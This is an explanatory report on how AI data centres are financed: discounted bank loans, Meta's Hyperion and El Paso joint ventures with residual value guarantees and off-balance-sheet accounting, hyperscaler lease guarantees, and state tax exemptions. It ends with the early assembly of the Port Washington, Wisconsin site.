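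Borrowers can pay less interest when investor demand for a loan is strong. Lambda (2026) reports that investors wanted more of its August chip loan than was available, so the banks cut the interest rate by 0.75 percentage points during the sale, to 3 points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing. The cut saves Lambda about $7 million in the first year.

Sales of some much larger loans have stalled. In September 2026, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the New Mexico loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体. Healthy loans normally trade close to their full value. At those prices the whole loan would be worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. The banks have had to keep more of it than they planned, according to 高. SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), a weak source because it is an AI-written news summary,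 reports that by October the $38 billion package had gone unsold for more than six months.

Oracle's credit is one reason. S&P downgraded the company in July 2026, and its rating is now one step above junk. Buyers of the New Mexico loan also have to worry about the site. 钛媒体 links the loan's fall to local opposition. Salas (2026), in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, reports that Oracle has invoked a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from duties it cannot meet because of events beyond its control. Lenders who expected rent from a fixed date may now have to wait.

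A bank that can't sell its share of a loan at full price can keep it and collect the interest, or sell at a loss. Keeping it costs nothing immediately if the borrower keeps paying. But banks limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so a bank at its limit for Oracle has to turn down the next campus that Oracle leases. Selling can lose far more than the bank earned in fees. If 20 banks had equal shares of the New Mexico loan, each would hold $900 million. A bank that had earned a 1.5% fee would have made $13.5 million, and would lose $90 million by selling at 90 cents on the dollar.

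Some lenders have started to sell anyway. Ehsan's *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 an unnamed seller offered about $500 million of shares in a dozen data-centre loans, including one connected to the site where Oracle issued its notice. Less than two weeks later, 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) reported that the Dutch bank ING and the French bank Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million between them, partly because they feared tighter regulation after the midterm elections. The two reports may describe some of the same loans. Even if they don't, the total of $1.3 billion is only about 2% of the debt in the New Mexico loan and the $38 billion package, so most banks are still keeping their loans.

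The discount also matters to developers, because it indicates what investors would charge for a similar new loan. Suppose a loan pays 6.5% interest and repays its principal in four years. An investor who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar earns about 9.6% a year, roughly three percentage points more than the original lender. If the 175-megawatt project's interest rate rose by three points, from 7% to 10%, its $300 million of income would support $2.0 billion of debt instead of $2.4 billion. The developer would have to find more equity, negotiate a higher rent or offer less for the next farm it buys.

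## Joint ventures and guarantees that shift debt away from the technology company

A technology company with strong credit can have investors pay for its data centre without reporting the loans as its own debt. To do this, it lets an investment firm own most of the campus, rents the campus on a short lease and promises to cover much of the investors' loss if it leaves. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, a campus on former farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Fortune (2025) called the bond sale that financed it the largest private debt offering ever.

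### The land at Franklin Farms

Louisiana bought Franklin Farms, 1,440 acres of soybean, grain and corn fields, in 2006, hoping to attract a Toyota factory. That deal fell through, and the state tried for nearly two decades to market the land, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (Riegel, 2025). When Meta asked to buy it in 2024, state law required public bidding for a sale. The state instead gave Meta a long-term lease and promised to work on changing the law. It also kept the right to take back the land if Meta invested too little.

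In September 2025 Meta exercised an option to buy 1,420 of those acres for $12.5 million, according to Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site*. That is about $8,800 an acre, less than half of what Meta paid in Beaver Dam and about 1.5 times the national average for cropland. The state wanted investment and jobs more than a high price, and it had failed for years to attract anyone else. Meta completed the purchase about a month before it announced the joint venture, probably because it wanted to own the site before bringing in investors.

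Meta also bought about 1,200 adjoining acres from private owners for an undisclosed price. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a purchase of about 1,400 acres next to a site it put at 2,250 acres. Some of the private land may be in both counts, so the campus covers at least 3,600 acres but possibly not much more.

The planned investment has grown even faster than the site. Meta announced a $10 billion project in December 2024, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reports a fivefold increase since then. The joint venture covers about $27 billion of buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the capacity as 2,064 megawatts, so the cost is about $13 million a megawatt. That matches the earlier estimate for a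 data centre without chips, which Meta has to buy separately.

### How the money moves

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. At closing, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, according to Meta (2025). Meta therefore got back much of what it had already spent, and it now has to fund only a fifth of the construction cost.

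Most of Blue Owl's share is borrowed money. According to TipRanks, a company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds to investors including the asset managers Pimco and BlackRock, while Blue Owl put in $2.5 billion of equity. Beignet is probably the company through which Blue Owl holds its 80% stake, because Meta said the debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl was raising. Some reports instead describe Beignet as the joint venture itself.

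The bonds and equity come to $29.8 billion, while 80% of the construction cost is $21.6 billion. Much of the $8.2 billion difference will probably cover interest until Meta's rent begins. The bonds pay 6.58% and the leases start in June 2029, according to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that relays details from S&P's report. Beignet therefore owes about $1.8 billion of interest a year, or about $6.5 billion before it receives any rent.

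| Period | Who pays whom | Who bears the main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, until 2029 | Bond investors lend to Beignet, which pays for 80% of the work. Meta pays for 20% | The venture covers overruns of up to 5% of the budget. Meta covers anything above that |
| First lease, 2029 to 2033 | Meta pays rent to the venture. Beignet uses its share to pay bondholders, and Blue Owl keeps what is left | Meta owes the rent |
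| Renewals, up to 2049 | The same, for as long as Meta renews | Meta covers a fall in the campus's value, up to a limit. Investors bear any loss beyond it |

Meta has accepted construction risks that a landlord would normally bear. If the campus opens late, Meta must still pay full rent, though it receives credits that the venture refunds gradually.

The first leases last only four years. Meta reports that it has committed to pay $12.31 billion over that period, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet receives 80% of that, it gets about $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly what it would need to repay $27.3 billion in equal yearly amounts over 20 years. On that schedule, it would still owe about $24 billion when the first leases end. Actual rent and repayments may vary from year to year, but four years of rent cannot repay the bonds. Investors therefore needed another promise from Meta. That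 promise set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

### What Meta owes if it leaves early

The promise is a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and the buildings are then worth less than a set amount, Meta pays the difference:

*Meta's payment = guaranteed amount − value of the campus*

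Meta pays nothing if the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount, which started at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation and depends on conditions that Meta's quarterly report does not specify.

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, after its first four years, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion and Beignet still owes $24 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that bondholders have the first claim on all the money.

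| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Left for the venture's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $11 billion |
| $25 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |

Bondholders are repaid in full even if the campus loses most of its value, as long as Meta can pay. They would lose money if the guaranteed amount fell faster than the debt. For example, if the guarantee were only $20 billion in 2033 and the campus were worth $5 billion, the campus and Meta's payment would together bring in $20 billion, leaving bondholders $4 billion short.

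Blue Owl may also be protected. Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta would pay Blue Owl enough to recover its investment and make a profit. If so, Blue Owl risks much less than the owner of an ordinary leased data centre.

The guarantee also seems to last long enough to protect the bondholders. Meta can renew the lease four times, for a total term of 20 years, so its last chance to leave early comes after 16 years. If it renews then, it owes rent until 2049, about when the bonds mature.

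Naveen Sarma of S&P told PitchBook that Meta wanted to be able to leave if its strategy changed or "this 'bubble cracks'". The guarantee makes the lease much less useful if the bubble cracks, because the campus would lose value if AI demand collapsed, and Meta would then owe the most. The lease helps Meta more if its own plans change while other companies still want data centres, since it could then leave without paying anything.

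### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a company must consolidate another entity, which means including the entity's debts in its own accounts, if it has both power over the decisions that most affect the entity's results and a potentially significant share of the gains or losses. Meta's guarantee exposes it to very large losses, so whether it must consolidate the joint venture depends on who has power over those decisions.

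Meta manages the construction and the property, and it leases the whole campus. But it concluded that the most important decisions are about finding later tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not have power over those decisions. That conclusion is debatable, because nobody has to find another tenant unless Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to leave.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgment. EY called its review "especially challenging", according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), which argues that other companies cannot count on the same result because another auditor could decide a similar case differently.

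Meta's own rent obligation is also off its balance sheet for now, because the leases do not begin until 2029. Meta will then have to record the first four years of rent as a liability. It must add the rent for a renewal only once it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which may not be until shortly before the lease ends. At an interest rate of 6%, rent of $3.1 billion a year creates a liability of about $11 billion over four years, or about $35 billion over twenty.

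A tenant records a liability for a residual value guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Meta says payment is not probable and has recorded no liability.

These rules can leave out both the rent Meta will owe if it renews and its guarantee of the campus's value if it leaves, even though one of the two will apply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews and, if it leaves, a 50% chance that the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount. The later rent does not count because a 60% chance is not reasonable certainty. The guarantee does not count either, because the chance of a payment under it is only 20%.

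### Whose debt is it?

Critics say the bonds are effectively Meta's debt, and bond prices lend some support to this view. Beignet's bonds paid 6.58% when Meta's own long bonds paid about 5.44%, a difference that initially cost roughly $310 million a year. findvalue23 puts the extra cost at $6.5 billion over 24 years, but this assumes Beignet repays no principal until the end. With gradual repayment, the extra cost is closer to $5 billion. The bonds rose by about 10% when trading began. At that price, a new buyer earned roughly 5.6%, very close to the return on lending to Meta directly.

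Large investors also seem to count their exposure to Beignet and Meta together. According to a column in the Macau Daily Times, managers such as Pimco see Beignet as a Meta subsidiary, and after buying its bonds they had to sell some of their Meta bonds to limit their total exposure to the company.

The rating agencies disagree about how to treat the guarantee. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, according to The Information. S&P did not add the guarantee to Meta's debt, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. In February 2026 Moody's warned that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" and said it might adjust their debt figures itself. Moody's analyst David Gonzales said the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail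 off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

Under S&P's approach, Meta's measured debt could jump in a downturn, just when the company most needed to borrow. S&P said it could start counting the guarantee later, presumably if the value of the campus fell towards the guaranteed amount. That would probably happen when demand for AI was falling and Meta's other data centres were losing value too.

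Some critics compare these deals with Enron, an energy company that failed in 2001 after misleading investors about what it owed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, reports a Nikkei study of five companies under a headline about the "trick that toppled Enron", but states that it is all legal. Meta does publish the most it could lose on Hyperion, which was $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026, or 70% more than the campus costs to build. That figure includes the $28 billion guarantee, the $12.31 billion of rent, Meta's $2.37 billion stake and the money it has yet to put in.

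Meta says that the guaranteed amount falls over time but does not say how fast, so an outsider cannot work out what leaving in 2033 or 2037 would cost.

The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) compares Hyperion with the 2008 financial crisis, when banks suffered from risks they had moved off their balance sheets. The comparison is partly right, since losses at the campus could return to Meta through the guarantee. But many of the banks' vehicles had to renew their borrowing every few months and failed when investors stopped lending. Beignet's bonds last about 24 years, so investors cannot demand their money back in a panic.

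Defenders can also point out that Meta has given up most of any rise in the campus's value, since 80% of the gain would belong to Blue Owl's funds. Meta can leave without paying anything if the campus holds its value. A company that borrows to build its own data centre keeps the whole gain but can't return the building to anyone.

Beignet's bondholders depend on Meta for nearly everything they are owed, although the deal is not identical to a Meta bond. A fair comparison between Meta and a company that borrows directly would count the bonds as part of Meta's debt. Together with a similar deal in Texas, they total $39.8 billion, more than a third of the roughly $109 billion that Meta owes its own bondholders.

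The venture may also have changed who is financially responsible for the campus's electricity contract. Laidley, a company that belonged to Meta, signed a 15-year agreement with the utility Entergy, which is building three gas plants to supply the site. Miller, a lawyer for two advocacy groups, says that Laidley now belongs to Beignet and argues that this weakens the guarantee Meta gave as Laidley's parent. A signed guarantee does not normally lapse when the guarantor sells the company, but that depends on its wording. In January 2026 the groups asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate and to require a new guarantee from Laidley's current parent.

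### Repeating the deal in El Paso

In July 2026 Meta announced a second venture, with the asset manager BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The terms are nearly the same as those of the first. BlackRock's funds own 80%, and Meta has four-year leases that it can renew four times. Meta also guarantees the value of the campus for 16 years, up to a limit that starts at about $13 billion, according to Meta (2026).

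The project will cost about $14 billion. At closing, Meta was to contribute land and unfinished buildings worth $2.3 billion and receive $1 billion in cash, while BlackRock's funds paid in $4.9 billion. That leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion in the venture, roughly its 20% share.

In both deals the guarantee is slightly larger than the debt, by $0.5 billion on $12.5 billion of borrowing in El Paso and by $0.7 billion on the Hyperion bonds. Meta's advisers probably set the limit on each guarantee high enough to cover the lenders in full at the start, which is another reason to treat the bonds as close to Meta's own debt.

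The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reports that Fitch expected to rate the El Paso bonds AA−, a notch above S&P's preliminary A+. A second agency's rating was useful because only S&P had rated Hyperion. Capacity, a telecoms publication, reports that borrowing costs were visibly higher by the time of the El Paso sale, despite the good ratings. Higher interest on the bonds raises Meta's rent.

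S&P has become more cautious about these structures in general. In a later report on hyperscalers, summarised by Channelwise, it said joint ventures and residual value guarantees were making companies' credit harder to analyse. It also expected all six hyperscalers it studied to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027.

### Guaranteeing another company's lease

A hyperscaler can also support a data centre that it neither owns nor rents. Google has done this for Fluidstack, a neocloud that leases space at former crypto-mining sites. The miners have land and electricity, but lenders are reluctant to rely on a young company for 10 or 15 years of rent. Google promises to pay the rent if Fluidstack does not, so the miners can borrow against Google's credit.

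The guarantee can let the landlord borrow much more at the same rent. In the earlier example of a 175-megawatt data centre with a weak tenant, a full guarantee could increase the loan by up to $1.1 billion.

The guarantor helps get a data centre built without spending anything at first. It generally has to record the value of its promise when it signs, but this is far less than the rent it might owe. If the rent comes to $4.5 billion over 15 years and there is a one-in-ten chance that the guarantor has to pay half of it, the guarantee is worth about $0.2 billion. That may be a fair average, but many neoclouds could fail in the same downturn, and a hyperscaler that had guaranteed ten such leases might have to pay on most of them at once.

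Lenders examine when the guarantee starts and how much it covers. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, says that bonds fall below investment grade if the hyperscaler's support is limited or begins only when the rent does. A guarantee that starts with the rent may not help if the tenant fails during construction. If rent is $300 million a year, a guarantee capped at $1.5 billion covers only five years of a 15-year lease.

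The guide also warns that letting a tenant freely transfer its lease to a weaker company undermines the loan. The landlord should therefore be able to refuse a transfer, and the original guarantor should stay liable unless the new tenant meets an agreed standard.

Two bond sales by the same developer, about six weeks apart, give a rough idea of how investors compare a guarantee with a direct lease. The projects had similar construction contracts. At River Bend, in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guarantees an unrated tenant's lease. At Beacon Point, in Texas, the tenant is itself a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating. The interest rate on Beacon Point's bonds was about 0.2 percentage points lower, which saves about $2 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed. Clifford Chance cautions that the timing and the protections during construction also differed. Still, the small gap suggests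 that investors consider a good guarantee nearly as safe as a hyperscaler's own lease.

A parent company can guarantee its own subsidiary in the same way. In May 2026 the developer Related Digital and Blackstone raised $14 billion for a 974-megawatt campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan. An Oracle subsidiary leases all four buildings and Oracle guarantees the rent, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026).

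| Campus | Debt | What the technology company promises | Rating of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | $27.3 billion | Meta: four-year leases and a guarantee of up to about $28 billion | A+ from S&P |
| El Paso, Texas | $12.5 billion | Meta: four-year leases and a guarantee of up to about $13 billion | AA− expected from Fitch, preliminary A+ from S&P |
| Washtenaw County, Michigan | $14 billion | Oracle: guarantee of its subsidiary's rent | BBB from KBRA |
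| Beacon Point, Texas | Not reported | A hyperscaler: its own lease | Baa2 from Moody's |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Not reported | A hyperscaler: guarantee of an unrated tenant's lease | BBB− from S&P and Fitch |

The ratings in Michigan and Louisiana differ mainly because Meta has much stronger credit than Oracle. The value of a guarantee also depends on the guarantor's credit in later years. S&P downgraded Oracle two months after the Michigan bond sale, and the bondholders have no other company to turn to for the rent.

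## Tax exemptions and other public money

Governments also help pay for data centres, mostly by giving up tax revenue. Wisconsin Watch reports that 38 states offer data centres tax breaks. The most valuable is usually an exemption from sales tax on equipment.

### How each concession enters the accounts

A hyperscaler that buys $10 billion of equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax saves $600 million immediately if the purchase is exempt. That is six times the $100 million price of the land for the hypothetical 1,000-acre campus. The campus needs about $25 billion of chips and related equipment, so exempting all of it would save about $1.5 billion, or 4% of the $38 billion total cost.

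The saving recurs because chips need replacing long before the building does. Guo and Seshadri say in *Winning the AI Race* (2026) that companies replace servers every three to five years. If the hyperscaler buys $25 billion of equipment at the start of a 20-year lease and again every five years, it avoids $6 billion of tax over the lease, worth about $3.7 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. In Georgia, maintenance and replacement at existing data centres already account for 37% of the year's $15.6 billion of exempt purchases, according to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (2026).

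The hyperscaler gets most of the benefit of these exemptions because it buys the chips, but a landlord can gain too. Virginia exempts generators and cooling equipment, and Wisconsin also exempts construction materials. The developer in an earlier example, which required a 12% yield, could pay about $700,000 an acre for land. A 6% tax on $5 billion of power and cooling equipment would add $300 million to its costs and reduce what it could pay to about $400,000 an acre. Where developers compete for sites, part of the tax a state gives up may therefore go to landowners and resellers.

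A property-tax abatement lowers a yearly cost, which the tenant usually pays under a triple-net lease. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a representative complex near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion, including equipment. It would owe $33.6 million of property tax, of which local governments abate $5.9 million. If two-thirds of its value is equipment that the owner replaces every five years, an exemption from Georgia's combined sales tax of about 7.5% saves an average of $20 million a year. The sales-tax exemption is therefore worth more than three times the abatement, though abating the whole property-tax bill would be worth more than the exemption.

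With tax increment financing, a developer may have to pay for roads and pipes first, as Vantage will in Port Washington, and then wait years to be repaid from property tax. A developer that spends $100 million and gets back $5 million a year for 20 years, without interest, recovers about $53 million in today's money at a 7% discount rate. Guo and Seshadri point out that if the project would have come without this financing, the district only redirects tax that the project would have paid anyway.

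A state-prepared site can save the buyer money on land, but the discount is small next to the tax exemptions. Meta would have paid Louisiana about $16 million more for Franklin Farms at the price per acre it paid in Beaver Dam. Existing roads, pipes and permits are worth more if they let a campus open sooner. Microsoft inherited infrastructure in Mount Pleasant that public bodies had built for Foxconn, but it did not get a state package like the $2.85 billion in credits Wisconsin had offered Foxconn.

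The federal concession changes when a company pays tax. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the right to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in its first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can reduce that year's tax by $2.1 billion. Without the first-year write-off, it would spread the same deductions over six tax years. Taking them early is worth about $260 million at a discount rate of 8%. The $600 million sales-tax exemption is worth more. Its value after federal income tax is about $470 million, because the company could have deducted the sales tax. A company with no taxable profit has to wait to use the write-off, and most of a building's structure doesn't qualify. The write-off makes it cheaper to build in the United States but does not favour any one state.

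### What the states say they are giving up

Official estimates cover different periods and taxes, so they are hard to compare.

| State | Revenue forgone | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | $1.5 billion | Construction of four projects, planned for 2024 to 2028 | State sales tax |
| Wisconsin | $369 million a year | After the four projects open | State sales tax |
| Virginia | $1.94 billion | Fiscal 2025, the year to June 2025 | State and local sales tax |
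| Georgia | $474 million | 2025 | State sales tax, one exemption |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, the year to June 2026 | State and local sales tax, two exemptions |

The often-quoted $2 billion for Wisconsin's exemption is a projected total, not a yearly cost. Wisconsin Watch takes the figure from the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau, which projects the two amounts in the table: $1.9 billion for construction and the first year of operation, and $2.2 billion once a second year is included. By the time of Guo and Seshadri's paper, the exemption had cost the state only about $70 million.

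Guo and Seshadri put the cost of Virginia's exemption at $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, which includes local tax. Virginia's basic local sales tax is 1%, or $0.33 billion on the $33.2 billion of exempt purchases. Subtracting that from the higher figure leaves $1.6 billion, so the two figures are probably consistent. Data-centre operators reported the purchase amounts, and the state did not check them.

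Georgia's latest figure is the least certain, because it is a projection that the state has already revised sharply. Eight months earlier, the governor's budget office had expected to forgo only $327 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). Other states have also underestimated the cost of their exemptions. Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025 and later put the cost above $1 billion. Ohio forgave $1.6 billion, compared with a projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

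These programmes usually have no spending limit, so their cost rises with every chip a company buys. States also do only limited checks on who qualifies. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* that Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 qualifying data centres and found six that broke the rules.

### Do exemptions change where companies build?

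The tax revenue a government gives up is a real loss only if the data centre would have come without the exemption. Studies give widely different estimates of how often that happens.

Virginia's report assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere. That figure comes from a 2019 review by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The report estimates that two years of investment will generate $5.35 billion of state and local tax over five-year periods, compared with $3.23 billion of forgone sales tax. The net gain is $2.11 billion. Without the exemption, Virginia would lose the tax from projects that went elsewhere but collect both kinds of tax from those that stayed:

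*Revenue without the exemption = share that comes anyway × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)*

The exemption pays for itself only if it attracts at least 75% of the investment.

| Share of investment the exemption attracts | Net revenue with it | Revenue without it | Gain or loss from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, Virginia's assumption | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion gain |
| 75% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | About zero |
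| 30% | $2.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.9 billion loss |

The 30% in the last row is Justice and Shepherd's (2025) estimate for Georgia, from *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for the state auditor. They used a fixed-effects regression, which removes permanent differences between places and compares changes over time, and adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They concluded that 70% of Georgia's data-centre activity would have happened anyway.

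Their 2022 study had borrowed Virginia's figure of 90% because they had too little data, so the two states' earlier estimates did not support each other. The new estimate is better evidence, but it has weaknesses. Justice and Shepherd estimated data-centre employment partly from floor area. A regression like this can also mislead if states pass exemptions when they already expect data centres to arrive. Atlanta is also an established market with trained builders and suppliers, so a state without those advantages might depend more on its exemption.

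Justice and Shepherd also report that companies usually consider subsidies only once they have a shortlist of suitable sites. An exemption can still decide the outcome at that stage. In 2009, after Apple began to favour Virginia, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple then chose North Carolina. For a modern campus, a $1.5 billion exemption is large enough to matter when two sites can open on the same date, but it cannot make up for a lack of power.

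The result also depends on what other states do. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Watch that the state's $2 billion was "not really revenue that the state realistically could have ever captured". Guo and Seshadri, at the same university, note that nearly every competing state has a similar exemption but that investment varies greatly. Both can be right, because an exemption that 38 states offer doesn't distinguish any of them, but a state that withdraws it alone may lose projects. If all 38 withdrew it, far fewer data centres would move.

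### The arguments from jobs and local revenue

The industry's best argument is that data centres pay a lot of property tax. Virginia estimates that local governments receive $3.6 billion of the $5.35 billion. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data-centre company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that exemptions shift taxation from the state's sales tax to local property tax. His description is fair where local governments collect the property tax in full, but the state bears most of the cost of the exemptions, and counties without data centres share that cost without receiving the property tax. Microsoft could eventually generate more than $76 million a year for Mount Pleasant, though much of it will first repay the debts of the site's tax district.

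Construction work is a real but temporary benefit. According to Guo and Seshadri, Microsoft's first phase employed more than 3,000 workers at its peak. Construction employment in Racine County rose 17.4% in two years, compared with 7.1% across Wisconsin, while total employment in the county fell slightly. Nearly 550 people now work at the site, including contractors.

Justice and Shepherd describe a 2025 study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce that found $2.10 of tax revenue for every dollar forgone through tax exemptions. The study used an input-output model, which traces how spending passes through suppliers and workers. This kind of model can estimate what a data centre adds to the economy but can't show whether an exemption brought the data centre there.

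Critics emphasise how few permanent jobs the exemptions support. Virginia's data centres added 1,610 jobs in fiscal 2025, about one for every $1.2 million of tax forgone. Georgia's auditors attribute 8,505 construction-related jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the exemption. GPB (2026) reported that the auditors had corrected inflated numbers in an earlier version. Only about 560 of the operations jobs are at data centres, and many of the others are at suppliers and local businesses. The extra economic activity generated $41.5 million in state tax, or nine cents for each dollar forgone. Including local property tax would raise that figure, but that revenue does not go into the state's budget.

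Pat Wilson, the Georgia development official, also undercut the case for the exemption by telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the state had not focused on recruiting data centres in the past decade or so "because they're coming".

Some supporters defend the exemption on grounds other than jobs, arguing that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment businesses use to produce it. The Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy but a common shield* points out that other Wisconsin businesses get similar exemptions automatically. Guo and Seshadri accept the principle but object to making data centres win state approval for each project. They would honour existing approvals and replace future ones with an exemption for every business.

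### What changed in 2026

Several states acted without waiting for better evidence, and most of them paused new approvals rather than cancelling existing ones. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) and Leddy's *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* report most of the changes below. Gigafact (2026) reports Arizona's pause.

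| State | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington | Ended exemptions for replacement servers and refurbished data centres from July 1 |
| Ohio | Stopped considering new applications after its May meeting |
| Illinois | Stopped processing new agreements from July 1 |
| Arizona | Paused exemptions in its 2027 budget |
| Maine | Excluded data centres that open from August 1 from some incentives, including one for business equipment |
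| Nebraska | Ended data centres' access to a state incentive programme |
| Massachusetts | Held off on accepting applications |

Virginia kept its exemption but approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). In Pennsylvania, both chambers passed language to repeal the exemption in June, but it never reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Both main candidates for governor of Wisconsin said before the November election that they supported ending the state's exemption, as The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026) reported.

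Georgia's exemption survived the 2026 session. According to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* (2026), repealing the exemption alone would have raised only $47 million to $67 million of state revenue in the first year, because 82% of the purchases it covers also qualify for another exemption until the end of 2028. A bill that also closed the second exemption to data centres would have raised $365 million to $479 million.

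Washington's tax change shows how much revenue replacement servers can generate. The governor's office expects taxing them to raise $60 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise a little over $25 million.

Taxing replacements is also less likely to drive away an existing data centre, because its owner can't move the building or the power connection. But companies planning new campuses will consider this risk, and Venable advises them to settle in their contracts who pays if an exemption ends. In the 20-year example, replacement chips account for $2.2 billion of the exemption's $3.7 billion value, and a hyperscaler choosing a site can't be sure it will receive that part.

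## Port Washington, Wisconsin, from farmland to financed campus

Port Washington is a city of 13,000 people on Lake Michigan, half an hour north of Milwaukee. Until 2025 the land beyond its northern edge was mostly farms. Vantage now owns about 1,640 acres of it and is building a $15 billion campus there for Oracle and OpenAI. The table shows who controlled the site at each stage.

| Period | Who controlled the site | What they paid | What they added |
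|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, until September | A microchip maker, through a broker | Offered $42,000 an acre but did not buy | The first contracts with landowners |
| Late 2024 to June 2025 | Cloverleaf, a site developer | Not reported | More contracts, a utility's commitment, annexation and zoning |
| From June 2025 | Vantage, a data-centre developer | At least $125 million to landowners, and a sum to Cloverleaf | Ownership of the land, a city agreement, loans and construction |
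| From October 2025 | Oracle and OpenAI, as users | Rent, not reported | The demand that supports the loans |

### The chip factory

In 2024 a microchip maker was considering the site along with others in Indiana and Ohio. Ziehm reported in *Town land sought for sprawling data center* that Jeff Hoffman, a Milwaukee property broker, offered landowners $42,000 an acre. That was more than five times the average price of Wisconsin cropland. The state's economic development agency took part in the negotiations, and city officials signed a nondisclosure agreement. In September officials said that the chip maker was no longer considering the land and that Hoffman was marketing it for another project.

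The next buyer therefore started with a partly assembled site. Many owners had already signed contracts, and they had seen that someone would pay several times farm value. Hoffman was soon collecting more contracts, this time for a data centre. Rick Fellenz, a former town chairman with 25 acres, heard that 1,800 acres were under contract and that owners had to sign nondisclosure agreements. He had turned down an offer in July 2024, calling it "an insult", and turned down a similar one that autumn.

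### What Cloverleaf added

Three energy executives founded Cloverleaf in February 2024, according to Axios' *Power broker in AI boom draws takeover interest* (2026), and it had only about 30 employees two years later. In January 2025, Port Washington was the only project mentioned on its website, WPR reported.

Cloverleaf also needed electricity and a local government willing to approve the campus. The utility, We Energies, said it was "committed to adding capacity and infrastructure to serve this site". The farms lay in the Town of Port Washington, which has a separate government from the city. On January 21, 2025, the town and the city agreed on terms for annexation, and Cloverleaf signed its own agreement with the city. The city created a zoning district for data centres in April and changed its long-term land-use plan in May, according to a City of Port Washington fact sheet.

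BizTimes reported that Cloverleaf and city officials discussed a 1,900-acre campus that could use 3.5 gigawatts. Port Washington's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Project Plan* describes a smaller area of about 1,674 acres, all of which the city annexed in 2025.

In June 2025, less than a year after Fellenz's first refusal, the city announced that Vantage would take over. Cloverleaf had moved much faster than the three years developers often allow in an option. The chip maker's contracts and a supportive mayor, Ted Neitzke, saved Cloverleaf time.

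### What the landowners received

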